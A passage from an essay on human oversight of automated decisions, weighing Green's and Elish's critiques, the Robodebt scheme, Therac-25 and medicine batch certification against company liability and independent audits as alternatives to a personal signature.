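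The draft would let a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision using its output. In return, the manufacturer would have to keep records and monitor that person's performance, as it would for any other manual task. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of the model's errors the person catches, which many other oversight rules do not require anyone to find out.

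### Green's and Elish's objections

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may then legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can point to a human's final say to justify adopting a tool it couldn't otherwise defend. If the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that human.

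The evidence on the first point is mixed, because people checked well in some of the experiments described earlier and accepted wrong output in others. But oversight can legitimise a bad system even when the overseers do useful work. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20% of cases and officials catch half of its errors. One decision in ten is still wrong, and the officials' presence may discourage anyone from asking whether the agency should use the tool at all.

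Officials defended Robodebt's averaging of income as a "last resort", used only after a letter had given recipients a chance to correct the figures. This made the scheme sound fair, but many recipients never received the letter or didn't understand it.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then to submit the plan to public review. Such a rule would have made it harder for the department to launch Robodebt without disclosing the 95% mismatch it had found in 2014.

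In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who oversee automated systems may be blamed when those systems fail, even if they had little control. Elish compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming them protects the technology and its maker. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. Accounts of the crash stressed the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

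Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person. The first Therac-25 patient sued the hospital, the manufacturer and a service organisation. Elish's objection also applies less to a Qualified Person, who has expert training and can refuse to certify, than to an operator facing 40 unexplained malfunctions a day. This suggests that lawmakers should require a signature only from someone with enough time, information and power to refuse for good reasons.

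A job that passes this test may gradually stop passing it. If AI starts to assemble and summarise batch records, a Qualified Person may come to rely on the summaries. That person would be just as liable as before but would have less of the knowledge that justified the liability.

### Whether company liability or audits could replace a signature

One response to Elish would be to drop the signature requirement and make the company liable. The company chooses the design, staffing and pace of work, none of which the Hamilton operator could change. It can also usually pay more compensation than an employee. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive that treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable.

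Liability prevents harm only if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. A hypothetical company saves $1 million a year by removing a human check, and the removal causes $3 million of harm. If victims can prove their case for only a quarter of that harm, the company pays $750,000 and still gains $250,000. A company that causes a disaster may also go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone. When a government is liable, as in Robodebt, taxpayers pay.

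Independent audits can find patterns that someone signing one case at a time would miss. If an auditor had recalculated 200 averaged debts by hand and found mismatches at the same rate as the 2014 analysis, about 190 would have been wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted agencies to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

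But Robodebt already had outside overseers. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that it was satisfied the scheme raised accurate debts from the available information, and ministers then used the report to defend the scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal overturned individual debts because averages couldn't prove them, but the department corrected those cases and continued the scheme. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the department that had requested the advice never had it finalised. The government gave up averaging only in 2019, after two people had gone to court. These failures also count against Green's proposal, because a public review can fail in the same way if officials hide the facts. An auditor therefore needs access to the evidence and the power to halt the system.

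| Safeguard | When it acts | What it did or could have done about Robodebt | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on each debt | Before the demand goes out | Could have exposed missing pay data | Officials may sign without looking |
| Independent audit | Before launch, or after a sample of decisions | Could have exposed the 95% mismatch | Needs honest information and power to halt |
| Liability | After the harm | Helped force the government to repay people | Comes too late to prevent the first losses |

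The United States doesn't require a Qualified Person for medicines. Its rules give the manufacturer's quality unit the power to approve or reject a batch, and inspectors check the company. This suggests that a system can work without a personal certificate, but the quality unit is still made up of people who can stop a batch.

Liability and audits could most safely replace a signature where mistakes are easy to see and reverse, such as a wrong label in an app. A radiation overdose can't be undone, so something has to block it beforehand. A machine can do this, as the Therac-20's hardware did. A law could then require a named executive to certify, with evidence, that the blocking device works and that the company may rely on it. That would preserve personal responsibility without asking anyone to approve thousands of treatments, but nobody would look at an individual patient's case unless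 the device flagged it.
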